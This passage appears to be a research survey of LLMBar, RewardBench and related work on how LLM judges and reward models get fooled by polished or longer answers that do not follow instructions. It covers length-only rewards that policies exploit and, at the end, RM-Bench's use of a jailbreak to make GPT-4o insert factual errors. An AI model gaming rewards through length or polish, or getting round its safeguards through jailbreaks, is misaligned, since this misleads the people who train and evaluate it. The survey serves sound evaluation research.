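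GPTInst replaces the search with GPT-4. The team asked GPT-4 to write a new instruction whose correct answer would look as much as possible like a correct answer to the original without being one. ChatGPT then answered the new instruction. The team had tried using ChatGPT for both steps, but it almost always failed to write a suitable instruction. GPT-4 tended to swap one phrase for a related one, so these instructions are less varied than the Neighbor ones. For example, it changed a question about starting a conversation with a stranger into one about ending it.

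In one GPTInst pair, the question is what "smaller fish to fry" means. The answer labelled wrong fluently and accurately explains "bigger fish to fry" instead. The answer labelled right explains the phrase in the question as a preference for doing small tasks first. The right answer is better because it addresses the right phrase, but it is far from ideal, since "smaller fish to fry" is not an established idiom and neither answer mentions this.

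### Writing bad answers on purpose

For GPTOut, the team told GPT-4 to write an answer that seemed correct but was unhelpful. Most of its attempts were either correct or obviously wrong, such as an explanation of why 4/16 equals 1/4 that described the number 4 as playing hide and seek in the fraction. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) had similar trouble in *OffsetBias*, a project on training judges to resist surface appeal. They could not get GPT-4 to write wrong answers that were both tempting in a chosen way and hard enough. Asking for a particular kind of error, such as leaving out a necessary part, worked better.

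Some GPTOut labels are debatable. For the instruction "Make up a nickname for me," the answer labeled wrong is "Nickname", and the answer labeled right asks the user for an interesting fact to base a nickname on. Zeng and colleagues argue that hardly anyone would accept "Nickname" as a genuine nickname. But the other answer doesn't offer a nickname at all, so a careful reader who took the instruction literally could choose "Nickname".

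The researchers wrote the Manual pairs themselves, taking ideas from the other three subsets. In one pair, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The right answer is that there was an independence referendum. The wrong answer consists of three sentences about Catalonia's location, language, economy and independence movement, with no mention of the vote.

When a judge fails on a pair like this, the cause could be length, detail or tone. Park and colleagues grouped LLMBar pairs by the relative length of their answers and found that length began to sway a judge once the wrong answer was more than twice as long as the right one. In their own set of 80 test pairs, they kept the two answers within that ratio unless they wanted to test length.

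Zeng and colleagues also built some pairs for an extra set outside the 419 by choosing the answers first and then changing the instruction. They took a plain answer from LLaMA-7B and a more polished one from a dataset. A program then searched for a constraint on wording that the plain answer happened to meet and the polished one did not, and the team added it to the instruction as the first priority. A program can check which answer meets the constraint, so the label can't be disputed the way the nickname one was.

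### The eight-vote filter

Many candidate pairs fool nobody, so the LLMBar team filtered them. Zellers and colleagues (2018) had already used filtering to build *SWAG*, a test of commonsense reasoning. They began with one correct answer and many wrong ones for each item. They trained a model to tell the right answer from the wrong ones, replaced the wrong answers it identified with ones that fooled it, and repeated this for several rounds. LLMBar's filter drops whole pairs instead of replacing answers.

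Four ChatGPT-based judges compared the answers in each pair in both orders, giving eight votes. The team discarded a pair if most of the votes were correct, so it kept pairs with a 4–4 split. Four judges that always picked the first answer would produce a 4–4 split on every pair, even if the wrong answer was unappealing. ChatGPT judges often changed their choice when the answers swapped places, so the team may have kept some pairs because the judges were inconsistent.

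The filter also raises the share of mislabelled pairs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate pairs have the wrong label, and the judges' majority picks the truly better answer 80% of the time. The majority then disagrees with the label on 190 of the 950 correctly labelled pairs and 40 of the 50 mislabelled ones, so these pairs survive. Mislabelled pairs rise from 5% of the candidates to 17% of the survivors.

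In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found signs of this in real data. They filtered four older language tests with each of 18 models in turn. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the questions, then removed the questions the classifiers mostly got right. In two of the tests, five people had labelled every question. The stronger the filtering model, the less those people had agreed about the questions that remained. These questions could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the experiment could not show which.

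LLMBar guards against bad labels in its last step, in which the researchers read every surviving pair and corrected or discarded the faulty ones. The cube pair shows why this was necessary. When the judges voted, the supposedly right answer gave the wrong number, 144, so a judge had reason to reject it. The researchers corrected the number after the vote, so the final version may be easier than the one that passed the filter.

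### Do readers agree with the labels?

If many of the labels were wrong, careful readers would disagree about the pairs. The 94% agreement on LLMBar comes from two of the paper's authors, neither of whom had curated the data. They chose the same answer on 75 of 80 pairs, including 18 of the 20 Natural pairs and 57 of the 60 Adversarial ones. The 95% intervals are wide, roughly 70% to 97% for Natural and 86% to 98% for Adversarial. The agreement is good evidence that most labels are sound, but the samples are too small to show which set has clearer labels.

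They also measure how often the readers agreed with each other, and only indirectly how often they agreed with the gold label. If each reader matches the label with probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with each other with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

Setting this to 0.94 gives $a \approx 0.97$, so each reader would match the label about 97% of the time. But assuming independence is optimistic, because colleagues on one project may share a view of what counts as following an instruction. Two of them could accept a label that an outsider would reject, such as the one on the nickname pair.

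### What the filter does to the scores

ChatGPT cast all the votes, so the filter lowers ChatGPT's own score. Suppose a ChatGPT judge is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the candidate pairs and 30% of the time on the hard half, or 60% overall. If its eight votes on each pair are independent, the filter keeps about one in 200 easy pairs and 94% of hard ones. The judge's score then drops to about 30%, because nearly all the remaining pairs are hard. Another judge that was also right 60% of the time before filtering, but made its mistakes on unrelated pairs, would still score 60%.

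Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved that when a panel of models filters a benchmark, voting on the panel can never raise a model's own score. A model's vote affects an item only when the other votes leave it at the threshold, and then the item is kept if the model fails it and removed if the model solves it.

Li measured the loss by simulating panels from stored results. With eight models on the panel, a member lost 4.07 percentage points on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 6.48 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Larger panels reduced the loss, to 0.39 points with 96 models on BigCodeBench and 1.03 with 64 on MMLU. The proof applies only when the same outputs are used for voting and scoring. But when Li scored the BigCodeBench models on a different prompt format, they still lost about a third as much. That test is closer to LLMBar's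 situation, since Zeng and colleagues tested ChatGPT with several new prompts. All eight votes in LLMBar came from one model, so ChatGPT probably lost more than a single member of Li's panels did.

Filtering also distorts rankings. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, every model fell several places on data it had filtered itself, except the weakest models, which were already at the bottom of the rankings. No model rose. Filtering with a strong model also scrambled the order of the other models, partly because their scores became closer together. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after the strongest model filtered it, none scored above 45%. The team advises researchers not to use the filtering model to measure how hard a test is.

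LLaMA-2-70B-Chat was not used to select LLMBar's Adversarial pairs, but it scored about as low on them as ChatGPT, which was. The pairs therefore mislead more models than the one used to select them. ChatGPT's ranking relative to other judges is still unreliable.

A filter can also remove entire types of pairs. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that filtering can eliminate examples that test skills the task requires but the filtering model already has. For example, if ChatGPT judges always noticed an answer in the wrong language, LLMBar would contain almost no such pairs, and a new judge could miss that fault with little or no effect on its score.

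GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers in GPTOut, and Zeng and colleagues warn that this may give GPT-4 judges an unfair advantage there, presumably because a model that can plant a flaw may also be able to recognise it. But judges also tend to favour text from models similar to themselves, which would pull GPT-4 towards the wrong answer. GPT-4 never scored higher on GPTOut than on GPTInst with any prompt the team used. Any advantage was therefore too small to show in this comparison, though GPTOut may be the harder subset, which could hide an advantage. The same bias would pull ChatGPT judges towards the wrong answers in GPTInst, which ChatGPT wrote.

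### Contrasting instructions without a filter

Shortly before LLMBar appeared, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, built a test called Contrast Instructions from pairs of similar instructions, without an adversarial filter. The test draws on four datasets, covering Stack Exchange questions, translation, summaries and paraphrases of tweets. A program finds two instructions whose cosine similarity is between 0.75 and 0.9. For example, one instruction asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and its partner asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Each answer is the one that people preferred for its own instruction, so neither comes from a writer chosen to be weaker.

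Call the instructions $x_A$ and $x_B$ and their answers $y_A$ and $y_B$. Shen and colleagues count how often a reward model $r$ satisfies each of two conditions:

$$r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_A, y_B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_B, y_A).$$

The response consistency condition keeps the instruction fixed and changes the answer. The instruction consistency condition changes only the instruction. Because the answer stays the same, its surface appeal cannot affect the result.

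The effect of surface appeal on response consistency also cancels out on average. A reward model that ignored the instruction and always preferred the longer answer would score 50%, because it would be right for one instruction in each pair and wrong for the other. On LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, it would score far below 50%, because the longer answer is usually for the wrong instruction. Contrast Instructions can therefore show that a reward model is not using the instruction, and LLMBar can show that the wrong answer's appeal is misleading it.

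The team's reward models, built on LLaMA-7B, averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency, close to guessing. Three of the researchers, deciding by majority vote on 100 examples, reached 82.8% and 81.7%. Even they got about one in six wrong, probably because the team built the pairs automatically and didn't check each one by hand.

Ordinary preference tests barely revealed the problem. Training reward models on examples in the contrasting format raised response consistency to 64.2%, but it raised accuracy on the original datasets' test pairs only from 75.6% to 76.6%.

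### From test pairs to training pairs

Answering a slightly different instruction is an easy way to produce a wrong answer, and researchers soon used it to make training data for judges. Park and colleagues adapted the GPTInst method. They had GPT-4 alter an instruction and answer the altered version, and took the answer to the original from the weaker GPT-3.5 or from the source dataset. They discarded any pair that two judges both got right. This step and a check for faulty answers removed about 60% of what they had generated. Of the 8,504 pairs left, 3,062 used altered instructions.

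Adding these pairs to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter judge improved its accuracy on every LLMBar subset. The marked improvement on the hand-written Manual pairs suggests that the judge learned a broader skill, whereas a gain on GPTInst alone might have meant that it had learned to recognise how the pairs were built. However, there are only 46 Manual pairs, and their writers drew on the other subsets.

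Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, used a similar method with no human labels. A single model, Mixtral, wrote both answers, so neither was meant to be more polished. Their filter worked in the opposite direction from LLMBar's. They sampled 15 judgments of each pair and kept the pair only if at least one judgment picked the intended answer. This removes many mislabelled pairs, which helps when nobody checks the labels by hand, but it also removes the pairs that the judge always gets wrong, which are the most useful for an adversarial test.

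## How well do language models judge adversarial pairs?

In 2023, Zeng and colleagues tested five language models on LLMBar's Adversarial pairs, and three scored near or below chance. The models were GPT-4, ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and the open model Falcon-180B-Chat. When the prompt asked only for a choice, GPT-4 picked the right answer in 93.5% of Natural pairs and 73.1% of Adversarial ones. ChatGPT dropped from 79.0% to 32.0%. The best prompt the team found raised GPT-4's Adversarial score to 82.8%.

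The human readers agreed with each other on 95% of Adversarial pairs, which implies that each matched the gold label about 97% of the time. The best model judge was therefore about 14 points less accurate than a careful person.

These averages give each of the four Adversarial subsets the same weight, although Neighbor has almost three times as many pairs as Manual. If every pair counts equally, GPT-4's scores become 71.2% with the plain prompt and 84.5% with the best prompt. GPT-4 had the most trouble with Neighbor pairs, and the best prompt helped most on those pairs.

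### What happens when the answers swap places

Because the judge sees each pair in both orders, a pair counts as 1 if the judge is right both times and 0 if it is wrong both times. If the judge changes its choice, it is right exactly once, so the pair counts as one half. Let $g$ be the positional agreement, or share of unchanged choices, and let $c$ be the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. Accuracy is then

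$$A = c + \frac{1-g}{2}.$$

Since $c$ cannot be less than 0 or more than $g$,

$$\frac{1-g}{2} \le A \le \frac{1+g}{2}.$$

When Falcon reasoned step by step, its positional agreement across LLMBar was only 12%. Its accuracy therefore had to fall between 44% and 56%, however well it chose on the few pairs where it was consistent. It scored 51.7%, which is very weak evidence of whether it could tell the answers apart.

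The same formula splits a judge's score into its parts, because $c = A - (1-g)/2$. For the plain prompt on Adversarial pairs, it gives these percentages:

| Judge | Accuracy | Positional agreement | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Changes its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 89.0 | 68 | 21 | 11 |
| PaLM 2 | 60.7 | 75.5 | 48 | 27 | 25 |
| Falcon | 47.6 | 39.7 | 17 | 22 | 60 |
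| LLaMA-2 | 32.6 | 75.3 | 20 | 55 | 25 |
| ChatGPT | 32.0 | 53.9 | 9 | 45 | 46 |

LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT have almost the same accuracy, but LLaMA-2 stuck to the wrong answer on more than half the pairs, while ChatGPT changed its choice on nearly half. ChatGPT's score is low partly because ChatGPT judges had filtered the pairs. Falcon scored higher than both, mostly because it changed its choice so often that its score stayed close to 50%. A developer can find this inconsistency without any labels by asking the judge twice, but needs gold labels to find the errors that a judge makes consistently.

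### Older benchmarks barely separated these judges

Zeng and colleagues ran the same judges on three older collections of human preferences: FairEval, LLMEval² and MT-Bench. Weak and strong models scored similarly on these, and better prompts made little difference. Unreliable labels partly explain this, since human annotators averaged only 71.7% accuracy on FairEval. People also tend to prefer polished answers, so a judge swayed by polish will often agree with them.

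Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 38 models in *ReIFE*, using a prompt from LLMBar that adds some general rules. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scored 81.5% and a later version of ChatGPT scored 72.8%, a gap of 9 points. On LLMBar's Adversarial pairs, the gap was 43 points, 79.3% to 36.4%. The models also ranked differently on the two sets. Qwen-2.5-72B had the best MT-Bench score, 82.5%, but scored only 67.7% on Adversarial pairs. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 79.0% on MT-Bench and had the best Adversarial score, 88.6%.

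The team also ranked 375 combinations of model and prompt on each dataset. The rankings on Natural pairs and on MT-Bench were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation between Adversarial pairs and MT-Bench was 0.63. A developer who picked a judge by its MT-Bench score could easily end up with one that rates a polished answer above one that follows the instructions.

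### Which prompts help a judge?

Zeng and colleagues tried several ways of prompting the judges. The table shows GPT-4's results with each prompt on Adversarial pairs, in percent. Every prompt after the first includes the rules.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Positional agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.1 | 89.0 |
| Rules | 80.8 | 91.0 |
| Rules and self-written criteria | 82.0 | 88.3 |
| Rules and self-written reference answer | 82.6 | 88.0 |
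| Rules, criteria and reference answer | 82.8 | 88.2 |
| Rules, then swap and synthesise | 80.1 | 96.0 |
| Rules and a debate between roles | 78.9 | 83.0 |
| Rules and step-by-step reasoning | 76.6 | 87.6 |

The rules are about three sentences of general advice. They tell the judge to consider first whether an answer carries out the instruction, and only then its helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. They also tell it that an answer should contain neither more nor less than the instruction requires, and that the order of the answers should not matter. The rules account for most of the total improvement. GPT-4's score rose from 64.2% to 78.7% on Neighbor pairs but barely changed on GPTOut. The advice fits Neighbor pairs especially well because their wrong answers respond to a different instruction and often say more than the user wanted.

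For self-written criteria, the judge first writes up to three questions about what a good answer to the instruction would need. When the instruction was to give three tips for staying healthy, GPT-4 wrote questions about whether the answer had exactly three tips, whether they were relevant and whether it left out everything else. The judge then uses its questions to compare the answers. For a reference answer, the judge carries out the instruction itself before comparing the answers.

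Having the judge write its own reference answer can help far more than the table suggests. In an extra test, judges chose between answers to base-9 addition problems. GPT-4 was right only 21.3% of the time with the rules alone, but 93.5% with criteria and a reference, which let it check the answers against its own. The method needs a judge that can do the task. When ChatGPT wrote a reference, its Adversarial score rose only from 30.6% to 31.7%. Even GPT-4 did poorly on extra pairs that constrained the wording, for example to exactly 23 words. It scored 46.6% with the rules alone and 55.6% with criteria and a reference.

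In the swap-and-synthesise method, the judge sees the two answers in both orders and explains its choice each time. If the choices conflict, it reads both explanations and makes a final decision. This made GPT-4 more consistent but no more accurate. In the debate method, several copies of the model take on different roles and discuss the answers. Debate did worse than the rules alone.

Chain-of-thought prompting has the judge write a short explanation before it chooses. Compared with a prompt that gave the same rules but didn't ask for an explanation, it lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about four points, to 76.6%, which was still above the 73.1% from the plain prompt without rules. In the same comparison with rules in both prompts, PaLM 2's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.1%, and its positional agreement fell from 72.1% to 39.6%. ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 gained two or three points but remained far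 below chance.

Zeng and colleagues read the explanations and found that they often leaned even more towards the polished answer. For example, the instructions in another extra test deliberately asked for an unhelpful answer, so the helpful one was wrong. An older version of ChatGPT chose correctly 84.7% of the time with the rules alone, but only 29.7% when it explained itself first. In its explanations, it often ignored the unusual request and argued sensibly for the helpful answer.

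Some of the differences in the table are too small to trust. A two-point difference is about six of the 319 pairs, so the ranking of criteria against references could easily change with a new set of pairs.

### Judging each answer alone

A judge may identify the flaw in an answer and still choose that answer. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) had judges list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers in LLMBar's Adversarial pairs before choosing. The researchers then read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong choice, and 64 of them correctly described the flaw in the chosen answer.

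The team suspected that seeing the answers side by side draws attention to length and polish. They compared side-by-side judging with separate scoring, where the judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 on its own and the higher score wins. Separate scoring raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on Adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 52.4%, and GPT-4o's from 85.9% to 87.8%. It did worse on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69.4% to 52.3%. Part of that drop comes from ties between whole-number scores. But side-by-side judging was also more accurate on a set of 358 ordinary pairs without ties, where GPT-4o scored 93.9% with it and 90.2% with separate scoring.

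PRePair, the method the team proposes, combines the two. The judge assesses each answer in writing without seeing the other, then reads both assessments and chooses. In one pair, the instruction is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer lists about ten uses, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, and the other describes a robot vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 reasoned about both at once, it chose the list for its breadth. When it assessed the list alone, it noted that the answer should have given a single example, and it then chose the vacuum cleaner.

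| Judge, on Adversarial pairs | Side by side | With step-by-step reasoning | With PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0 | 63.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 83.1 | 86.2 |

Separating the assessments seems to matter. When Jeong and colleagues asked for the same two assessments in a single prompt that showed both answers, GPT-3.5 reached only 37.6%. PRePair needs two extra calls to the model per pair, though a developer who compares one answer with many others can reuse its assessment. It also lowered GPT-4's and GPT-4o mini's MT-Bench scores by about three points.

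The case against side-by-side comparison is weaker for strong judges. Zeng and colleagues also tried separate scoring with GPT-4 and found no real difference. With the rules, both methods averaged 80.8% on Adversarial pairs. Zeng and colleagues used whole-number scores from 0 to 9, while Jeong and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. This yields finer scores with fewer ties, which may explain part of the advantage Jeong and colleagues found for separate scoring with GPT-4.

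### No prompt suits every judge

With so few models in each experiment, a prompt can look good because it happens to suit one of them. Liu and colleagues therefore tried 15 prompting methods on each of 25 open models. On Adversarial pairs, the average score across models was 53.5% with the rules alone, 53.6% with step-by-step reasoning, and 54.1% with a majority vote over nine sampled chains of reasoning. The average was 58.3% for criteria with a reference and 61.8% for PRePair, the best method.

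PRePair's lead comes from the weaker models. For the strongest models, criteria with a reference answer worked better. The highest score for an open model using PRePair was 84.8%, while Llama-3.1-405B reached 87.8% with a reference answer written by GPT-4o.

More elaborate prompts often made judges worse. One method had the judge compare the answers separately on several qualities, including accuracy and fluency. It had the best average on Natural pairs and MT-Bench but scored only 42.3% on Adversarial pairs. Comparing fluency separately gives the judge another reason to choose the polished answer.

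The team also tested the prompts from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, three popular automatic benchmarks that use a judge to rank chat models. With GPT-4o as the judge, the three prompts scored 70.2%, 78.8% and 75.5% on Adversarial pairs, against 84.5% for the much simpler prompt with rules. All three beat the simple prompt on MT-Bench. The benchmarks may still rank models sensibly, because errors on single pairs can average out, but they would overrate a model that writes attractive answers that don't follow the instructions.

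### When polish is not the problem

A judge can also fail because it can't work out which answer is correct. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JudgeBench* with 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions with known answers several times each. They kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both answers, they are similar in style and a judge has to find the error.

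JudgeBench counts a pair as correct only if the judge gets it right in both orders (or gets it right in one and calls a tie in the other). In the terms used earlier, its score is close to $c$, not $A$. The paper compares judges with a random baseline of 50%, but a judge that guessed independently in each order would be right in both only 25% of the time. GPT-4o's score of 56.6% is therefore further above chance than the 50% baseline implies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%.

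Tan and colleagues scored five judges on the older benchmarks in the same way. Scores ranged from 37.9% to 72.2% on LLMBar's Adversarial pairs, from 69.0% to 79.5% on MT-Bench, and from 40.9% to 68.2% on FairEval. FairEval separated these judges more clearly than it had separated the judges of 2023, probably in part because the strict scoring penalises judges that change their choice.

On JudgeBench, a model's skill as a judge closely followed its ability to answer the questions. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The two abilities matched less closely within subjects. GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at solving it, but better at solving coding problems than at judging them. Claude's judging accuracy fell to 44.8% on a second set of pairs, which Claude had written itself.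 Models seem to have trouble spotting errors that they can't reliably avoid in their own writing.

### Do models trained to reason judge better?

Asking a chat model to explain itself is different from training it to reason. Developers usually train reasoning models on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics and code, rather than on judging. These models still did well as judges on both JudgeBench and LLMBar. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest. On LLMBar's Adversarial pairs, o1-mini scored 88.6% and GPT-4o scored 84.5%, although GPT-4o did better on the Natural pairs, 97.5% to 92.5%.

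Those comparisons are between different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the gap. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested the same small Qwen 3 models with and without a thinking stage. They used Chat Hard, a part of RewardBench made up mostly of LLMBar pairs, and showed each pair in both orders. Thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.1% to 78.8% and the 1.7-billion model's from 46.6% to 60.1%, but the 0.6-billion model's only from 44.5% to 46.6%.

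Thinking used a little under twice as much computation in the 4-billion-parameter model. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt used about seven times as much and reached only 69.4%. Thinking also made this model more consistent on Chat Hard, raising its positional agreement from 72.8% to 80.0%. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad out the wrong answers, the 4-billion-parameter model's consistency was 71.9% with thinking and 59.5% without.

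The 2023 finding about step-by-step reasoning therefore no longer holds for sufficiently large models that have learned to reason. One plausible reason is that training on checkable problems rewards a model for finding its mistakes, whereas a chat model asked for an explanation may just justify its first answer. The experiments don't test this directly.

Newer work suggests the benefit depends on the task. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two modes in Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Thinking helped most in mathematics and coding, but it helped little and sometimes hurt on safety and knowledge questions. In the cases they read, thinking was useful when the judge had to check something and harmful when it led the judge to consider irrelevant details. Judging an adversarial pair usually requires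 checking the answers against the instruction, which fits the large gain on Chat Hard.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found an effect in the same direction in larger models on a harder test, in which judges rank several answers by how well they follow an instruction. Switching off thinking lowered the correlation between GLM-4.6's ranking and the human ranking from 0.27 to 0.25. It lowered the correlation much more, from 0.42 to 0.28, when the judge had a list of the requirements to check one by one.

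Wen and colleagues say that LLMBar is approaching saturation. The low scores of 2023 came from models that few people still use. But a developer who runs a small model with thinking turned off, to save money on millions of comparisons, may still have a judge that gets about four in ten of these pairs wrong.

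## How do reward models score on adversarial pairs?

The first reward models tested on adversarial pairs did about as badly as the worst judges. Zeng and colleagues tested two reward models from AlpacaFarm, one trained on language models' choices and the other on people's. They also tested SteamSHP, a preference model, which reads both answers together as a judge does but is trained specifically to choose between them. The table gives the percentage of LLMBar pairs each model got right.

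| Model | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, model choices | 68.0 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 59.6 | 26.1 | 31.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, human choices | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 | 38.0 |
| SteamSHP | 63.5 | 23.1 | 26.1 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 31.1 |

The lowest figure, 17.9%, is 24 correct choices out of 134. A reward model gives each answer a fixed score, so it can't end up near 50% by changing its choice when the answers swap places, as Falcon did. SteamSHP's choice could change with the order, but its positional agreement was 88.8%. By the formula used for judges, it was wrong in both orders on about 63% of the Adversarial pairs and right in both on about 25%. All three models tended to choose the wrong answer regardless of order.

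The filter may explain part of the first model's low score, because that model learned from language models' choices and the ChatGPT judges that filtered LLMBar also came from AlpacaFarm. The second model learned from people's choices and still scored only 38.0%.

### Length as a shortcut

A reward model learns whatever predicts the choices in its training data, and length is easy to learn. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how far reward models rely on length by training them on three datasets: WebGPT, where people compared long answers to questions; Stack Exchange, where upvotes decided which answer was better; and RLCD, a set of conversations in which a language model wrote good and bad replies on request. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD, where 1 would mean scores rose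 exactly in line with length.

Longer answers are sometimes better, so a correlation between length and reward doesn't prove that the reward models were flawed. The team balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so most of that model's ability to predict people's choices was tied to length. On Stack Exchange accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, so that model had learned something besides length. On RLCD the correlation barely changed, at 0.62.

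Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that uses nothing but length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

An answer of the target length $L$ gets the top reward of 1. With $L = 156$ tokens, the setting for WebGPT, an answer half as long gets 0.5, regardless of its content. Policies trained on this formula beat the model they started from in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained on the learned reward models.

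Language models judged these comparisons, and they may favour longer answers too. But on WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though these answers were longer than those from the policy trained on the formula. The team suspects that the penalty for drifting from the starting model stops a policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it has to add description instead.

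Reliance on length could help explain the AlpacaFarm models' low scores on LLMBar's Neighbor pairs.

### LLMBar becomes part of RewardBench

In 2024 Lambert and colleagues included all 419 LLMBar pairs in RewardBench and used the benchmark to test more than 80 models. The LLMBar pairs make up most of the benchmark's 456-pair Chat Hard section. The other 37 come from MT-Bench and pair answers rated 7 or 8 with answers rated 5 or 6. A separate Chat section has 358 easier pairs, typically a strong model's answer and a much weaker model's.

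Many of the models on RewardBench had no separate reward model behind them. Their developers had used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the writer on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model. Such a writer still contains an implicit reward, which follows from the RLHF objective. RLHF maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy that does this best is

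$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the instruction, so it cancels when two answers to the same instruction are compared. The answer whose probability was multiplied by the larger factor during training wins. Suppose training doubled the probability of the plain library summary and tripled that of the warm one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards would be 0.07 and 0.11, each plus the same constant. The warm summary would win even if the model were still more likely to write the plain one.

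Dividing by the reference model's probability matters because a text's raw probability shrinks with every added word, so on its own it is a poor way to compare answers of different lengths. Liu and colleagues, who built RM-Bench, found that one DPO model averaged 58.8% with its reference model and 44.6% without it. When they compared DPO models with ordinary reward models trained on the same four datasets, the DPO models scored 2 to 5 points higher each time, but none averaged more than 62.1%.

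### An average can hide a result below chance

These are the scores of four models from RewardBench, in percent. The last five columns are the LLMBar subsets.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9 | 76.8 | 93.0 | 67.9 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 69.6 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9 | 57.2 | 91.0 | 31.3 | 39.1 | 76.6 | 47.8 |
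| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 57.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 46.8 | 71.7 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 81.6 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 80.6 | 57.6 | 51.1 | 67.4 |

ArmoRM had the best overall score of the open models, but it scored 20 points lower on Chat Hard than on Chat. Starling-RM-34B matched it on Chat and came fifth overall. The counts behind Starling's 57.2% on Chat Hard are less favorable than the score itself, which suggests the model is slightly better than guessing.

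| Subset | Pairs | Starling's correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | 34 |
| Natural | 100 | 91 |
| Neighbor | 134 | 42 |
| GPTInst | 92 | 36 |
| GPTOut | 47 | 36 |
| Manual | 46 | 22 |
| All of Chat Hard | 456 | 261 |

Starling got 125 of the 137 ordinary pairs right (91%) and 136 of the 319 adversarial ones (43%), for an overall score of 57.2%. LLMBar's method of counting the four Adversarial subsets equally would raise Starling's adversarial score to 48.7%, because its good result on the small GPTOut subset would count as much as its poor one on Neighbor. To know whether a reward model resists surface appeal, a developer has to look at the subsets separately.

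Lambert and colleagues think the adversarial pairs are hard because the two answers are similar in style and differ slightly in subject. That can't be the whole explanation, because a reward model that merely missed the difference in subject would score about 50%. Starling scored 31.3% on Neighbor, where the wrong answer is usually more polished.

Qwen1.5-14B-Chat and SOLAR have the opposite pattern. Qwen got 83.6% of the Neighbor pairs right, far more than ArmoRM, but only 57.3% of the easy Chat pairs, where the better answer is usually the more impressive one. Its high Neighbor score may simply reflect a bias towards plain answers. RM-Bench gives direct evidence of this bias in SOLAR, which chose correctly 69.4% of the time when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style and only 57.5% when the right answer did.

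### Separating correctness from style

RM-Bench, unlike Chat Hard, varies content and style separately. Liu and colleagues started by generating both right and wrong answers with GPT-4o, so that neither came from a stronger model. For mathematics and coding, they sampled several answers to each problem and used known solutions or test programs to find a correct one and an incorrect one. For general questions, they used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers. People then checked that the errors were there.

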